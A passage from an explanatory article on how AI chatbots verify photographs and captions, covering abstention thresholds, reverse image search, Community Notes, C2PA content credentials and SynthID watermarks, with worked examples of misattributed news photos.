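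Developers have to choose the threshold using test pictures, and a small test can mislead them. If 2 of 20 answers above the threshold are wrong, the measured error is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 28% (the upper 95% confidence limit). With 20 errors in 200 answers, the limit drops to 14%. *Look Again Before You Abstain* uses an upper limit of this kind to set the threshold, but the limit holds only if users' pictures resemble the test pictures, which may not be true of pictures from a war that has just begun.

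### When confidence is a poor guide

Selective answering depends on calibration. If a model is overconfident on pictures but still more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a higher confidence threshold for pictures can correct for this. Using a single threshold for text and pictures can hide the overconfidence, just as pooling the two can hide a large calibration error. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) proposes controlling error separately for different groups of questions, and text and pictures could be two such groups.

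If a chatbot's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, no confidence threshold for refusing will lower its error rate. A chatbot that declined 80 of the 100 pictures at random would get about 9 of the other 20 right and 11 wrong, so its error rate would still be 55%. Users might even trust its remaining verdicts more because it refused so often.

Poor image quality is a particular risk. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns of "a false sense of security" when a model receives fewer or lower-resolution video frames but its confidence doesn't drop enough. A compressed screenshot of a news photograph could cause the same problem.

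Letting the model decide when to decline is also unreliable. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research in which large models tended to answer incorrectly instead of declining when the supplied text was insufficient. The system in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) can answer "uncertain" and labels each verdict with the kind of source behind it, which can range from executed code to the model's own memory. But the model still decides whether the evidence is sufficient. *SAFE-MR* (2026) applies selective answering to pictures paired with text, using the NewsCLIPpings, VERITE and XFacta datasets.

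A developer could instead use a fixed rule, such as giving no verdict on a caption until a search has found an earlier copy of the picture. Such a rule doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, but it would block some correct verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested ten models on written claims, with rules meant to make each verdict traceable to a passage. The rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. In 27 cases, a model's verdict contradicted every passage it had assessed. The passages pointed to the correct label in 19 of those cases. Showing users the passages would have been more useful than showing them the verdict or a refusal.

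### Passing the question to a search tool

What happens after a refusal matters as much as the refusal. In the example with a 90% threshold, if users guess on the other 80 pictures and are right half the time, they are right on 58 of the 100, compared with 45 if they accept a verdict on every picture. If a tool or person that is right 85% of the time judges those 80 instead, the total rises to 86.

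The strongest evidence that retrieved material improves verdicts is for written claims. GPT-4o improved with PolitiFact summaries, and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center reports an average gain of 233% across all model versions tested. For posts with text and images, searches raised GPT-4o's accuracy on XFacta by 19 percentage points.

The system in *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) also checked text and images together, and had to detect misinformation and identify its kind. Its accuracy was 70.4% with all its tools, 67.2% without those for examining the image, 63.1% without those for checking text, and 58.3% without those for comparing the picture with the text. The comparison tools mattered most, which makes sense for false captions, because a genuine photograph and an accurate description of another event can each pass a separate check.

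A database of published fact-checks works well for old claims but contains nothing about a picture that appeared this morning. For photographs, the system should also search the database by image, since a new false caption may share no words with the old one.

A correct verdict can also rest on bad evidence. For *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), teams built systems to check real claims that combined images and text. A verdict counted only if the evidence behind it was good enough, and the winning system scored 0.5455 out of 1. The third-placed system (*AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, 2026) needed only one language model query per claim and one Google Lens search per image, so reverse image search need not be expensive.

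*COVE* (2025) describes a system that works out a photograph's true context before judging its caption. It collects captions from web pages that show the picture, along with related Wikipedia entries and automatic descriptions. A language model uses these to predict details of the context. The system fills some gaps from Wikipedia, then compares the caption with the predicted context. A user who saw the predicted place and date would have something specific to check, but a wrong prediction could still lead to a wrong verdict.

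The model also has to confirm that a match shows the same picture. In *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), removing the thumbnails from image-search results lowered average scores by about three points. Without thumbnails, the model could rely on a result about a different subject. A thumbnail of the Kharkiv kitchen might have prevented ChatGPT's mistake about the house in Morocco.

Reverse image search works less well for video. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) submitted 16 frames from each video to Google Lens, which found the original in 26% of cases. Repeated text searches found up to 60%, even though they examined at most six candidate videos, compared with up to 160 web addresses for Google Lens. Search engines don't reliably index the frames inside a video, so searching for a description of the video can work better than trying to match its frames.

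Search results can also mislead the system. In *DRNOISE* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.4 answered 81.7% of questions correctly with a clean collection of documents, but only 15.7% when the collection contained misleading ones. In another comparison, telling the agent to verify what it found raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100, but most of its answers were still wrong. For a viral photograph, the misleading documents may be reposts with a false caption, and these can far outnumber copies of the original.

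### Passing it to people

People can investigate pictures that tools can't resolve, but this takes time. Community Notes usually appeared hours after the first question to Grok. AI can help by drafting notes for people to judge. Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* describes an AI system that searched the web and X and wrote 1,614 notes on posts with text, images or video. More than 42,000 people rated these notes and human-written notes on the same posts.

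Raters with different political views rated the AI notes higher than the human ones. Centrists were about 10 percentage points more likely to find an AI note helpful than a human one. The advantage was smallest on posts about AI-generated content, an area where chatbots have often failed. Helpfulness ratings also don't measure accuracy. The AI notes usually arrived later than the human ones, because X required users to flag a post before an AI could write about it.

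### Signed records of where a picture came from

A camera or editing program can attach a record of a picture's origin to the file. The main standard is *Content Credentials*, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to C2PA's explainer, a credential contains statements about the file, such as when and where someone created it, what edits they made and whether they used AI. It also contains a *hash*, a string calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The device or program signs the record with a secret key. Software can later recalculate the hash and check whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

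A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the record, but the statements in it may still be false. According to Google Cloud's documentation, even an AI-generated image counts as "authentic" if it has valid credentials describing how it was made.

The place and date are also optional. C2PA's implementation guidance requires every standard credential to state whether the file was new or opened for editing, but its *FAQs* list time and place among the things a credential can include. A photograph may therefore have a valid credential that can't help a user decide whether it was taken in Gaza or Yemen.

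Many copies of pictures have no credential. A screenshot or a change of file format can remove it, although C2PA's standard allows software to find a stored copy through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. More photographs will probably have credentials in future, as 9to5Google reports that the camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phones adds them to every photograph.

### How an invisible watermark works

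*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google's watermark works. After a model generates a picture, a neural network called an *encoder* changes it in ways people can't see. A second network, the *decoder*, can later check for those changes without the original picture. The developers set how strong the signal must be for a positive result. In their tests, they set this threshold so that only 0.1% of unmarked pictures would be wrongly identified as watermarked.

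At that setting, a version for outside companies detected 99.72% of marked pictures even after the most damaging alteration tested, according to Rijo (2026), *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. The figure comes from Google's own testing and does not measure the accuracy of its public website.

A detected watermark doesn't show how much the AI changed in a picture. OpenAI warns on its help page that its signals can't show whether a picture is "presented in the correct context", or how far its tools generated or edited it. A genuine news photograph could therefore test positive because someone used AI to remove a scratch.

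A missing watermark is stronger evidence that a picture is genuine when more AI-made pictures carry one. Let *m* be the share of AI-made pictures with a watermark the tool can read. With Google's test figures, the chance of finding no watermark is 1 − 0.9972*m* for an AI-made picture and 0.999 for a genuine photograph. The table shows how finding no watermark changes the probability that a picture is AI-made, starting from 50%.

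| AI-made pictures with a readable mark | Chance of being AI-made after no mark is found |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |

The true share is probably lower among deliberate fakes, because someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no watermark. Heavy cropping or compression may also remove a watermark.

### What users could check in late 2026

Kohli (2026) announced Google's SynthID Detector, a public checking website, in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The main tools, including this one, differ in which signals and companies they cover.

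| Tool | What it checks | Whose watermarks it recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | SynthID and Content Credentials | Google's |
| SynthID Detector | SynthID | Google's, OpenAI's, Nvidia's and Kakao's |
| OpenAI Verify | SynthID and Content Credentials | OpenAI's |

Simons (2026), *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that Apple's watermarks were due to be added to the SynthID Detector's list. Gemini allows about ten image checks in 24 hours and can also read compatible credentials from other companies' products. OpenAI's checker is a separate website, so a user who only asks ChatGPT about a picture may not get the same check.

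OpenAI and Google interpret missing signals differently. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's checker draws no definite conclusion when it finds nothing. According to Google's help page, a missing SynthID mark means that Google's AI did not create or edit the picture. That claim is too strong, because Google acknowledges on the same page that many alterations can make the watermark undetectable.

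An image can be missing one provenance signal but have another. OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* includes a sample result in which the checker found a trusted credential but no SynthID watermark. The result lists the issuer, the model and the time of generation.

These checks would have shown that Grok was wrong about Mariam Dawwas only if the photograph had kept a record of its place and date. If al-Qattaa's camera had signed that record and it had survived reposting, a chatbot could have compared it with the caption. Such a record can still mislead. A person who photographs an old picture on a screen can get a valid credential with a new date. Location data can be false too, a problem the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* also raise.

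### A verdict or the earliest copy

A chatbot asked about the photograph of Mariam could give only a verdict:

> The caption is false. This photo shows a girl in Yemen in October 2018.

Or it could show a thumbnail of the earliest copy it found, with a link and the caption's details:

> The earliest copy I found is from Getty Images. According to its caption, Omar al-Qattaa photographed Mariam Dawwas in Gaza City on August 2, 2025.

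The user has to start a new search to check the first answer, but can check the second by comparing two pictures and reading one caption. If the chatbot has matched the wrong photograph, the user can see the mistake.

The earliest copy is more useful for disproving a date than for confirming one. A copy published in 2016 would prove that the picture wasn't taken in 2025, but a copy from August 2025 doesn't rule out earlier publication, and its caption could also be wrong. A caption that credits a named photographer and a news agency is more credible than one in an anonymous post. If the search finds no earlier copy, the answer should state only that, without calling the picture new or fake.

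Professional fact-checkers have similar reasons to want more than a verdict. Those interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) worried that automated verdicts could be biased and lack nuance. According to the paper, some fact-checking organisations, including Full Fact, publish their conclusions in one or more sentences instead of using a fixed label.

Finding the original can take several attempts. In September 2026, Lead Stories, a US fact-checking organisation, examined a post that put a picture of Melania Trump beside one presented as Caitlyn Jenner. The first Google Lens search did not find the source of the Trump picture, but some results showed more of the scene. Lead Stories followed these to a Reuters photograph with a caption giving the event and the photographer. For the other picture, Lens found only social media posts, but an invisible watermark showed that it came from OpenAI's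 tools. A single verdict of "real" or "AI-generated" for the whole post would have been wrong about one of the two pictures.

The second kind of answer takes longer to produce and read, but it makes checking easier. In the earlier example, a user who expected 85% accuracy had no reason to check, because the expected harm of a wrong verdict (0.75) was less than the effort of checking (1). If showing the original halved that effort to 0.5, checking would be worthwhile even though the user trusted the chatbot just as much. Since few people open links to sources, the thumbnail and caption need to be in the answer itself. A user who ignores those too is no better protected than one who sees only a verdict.
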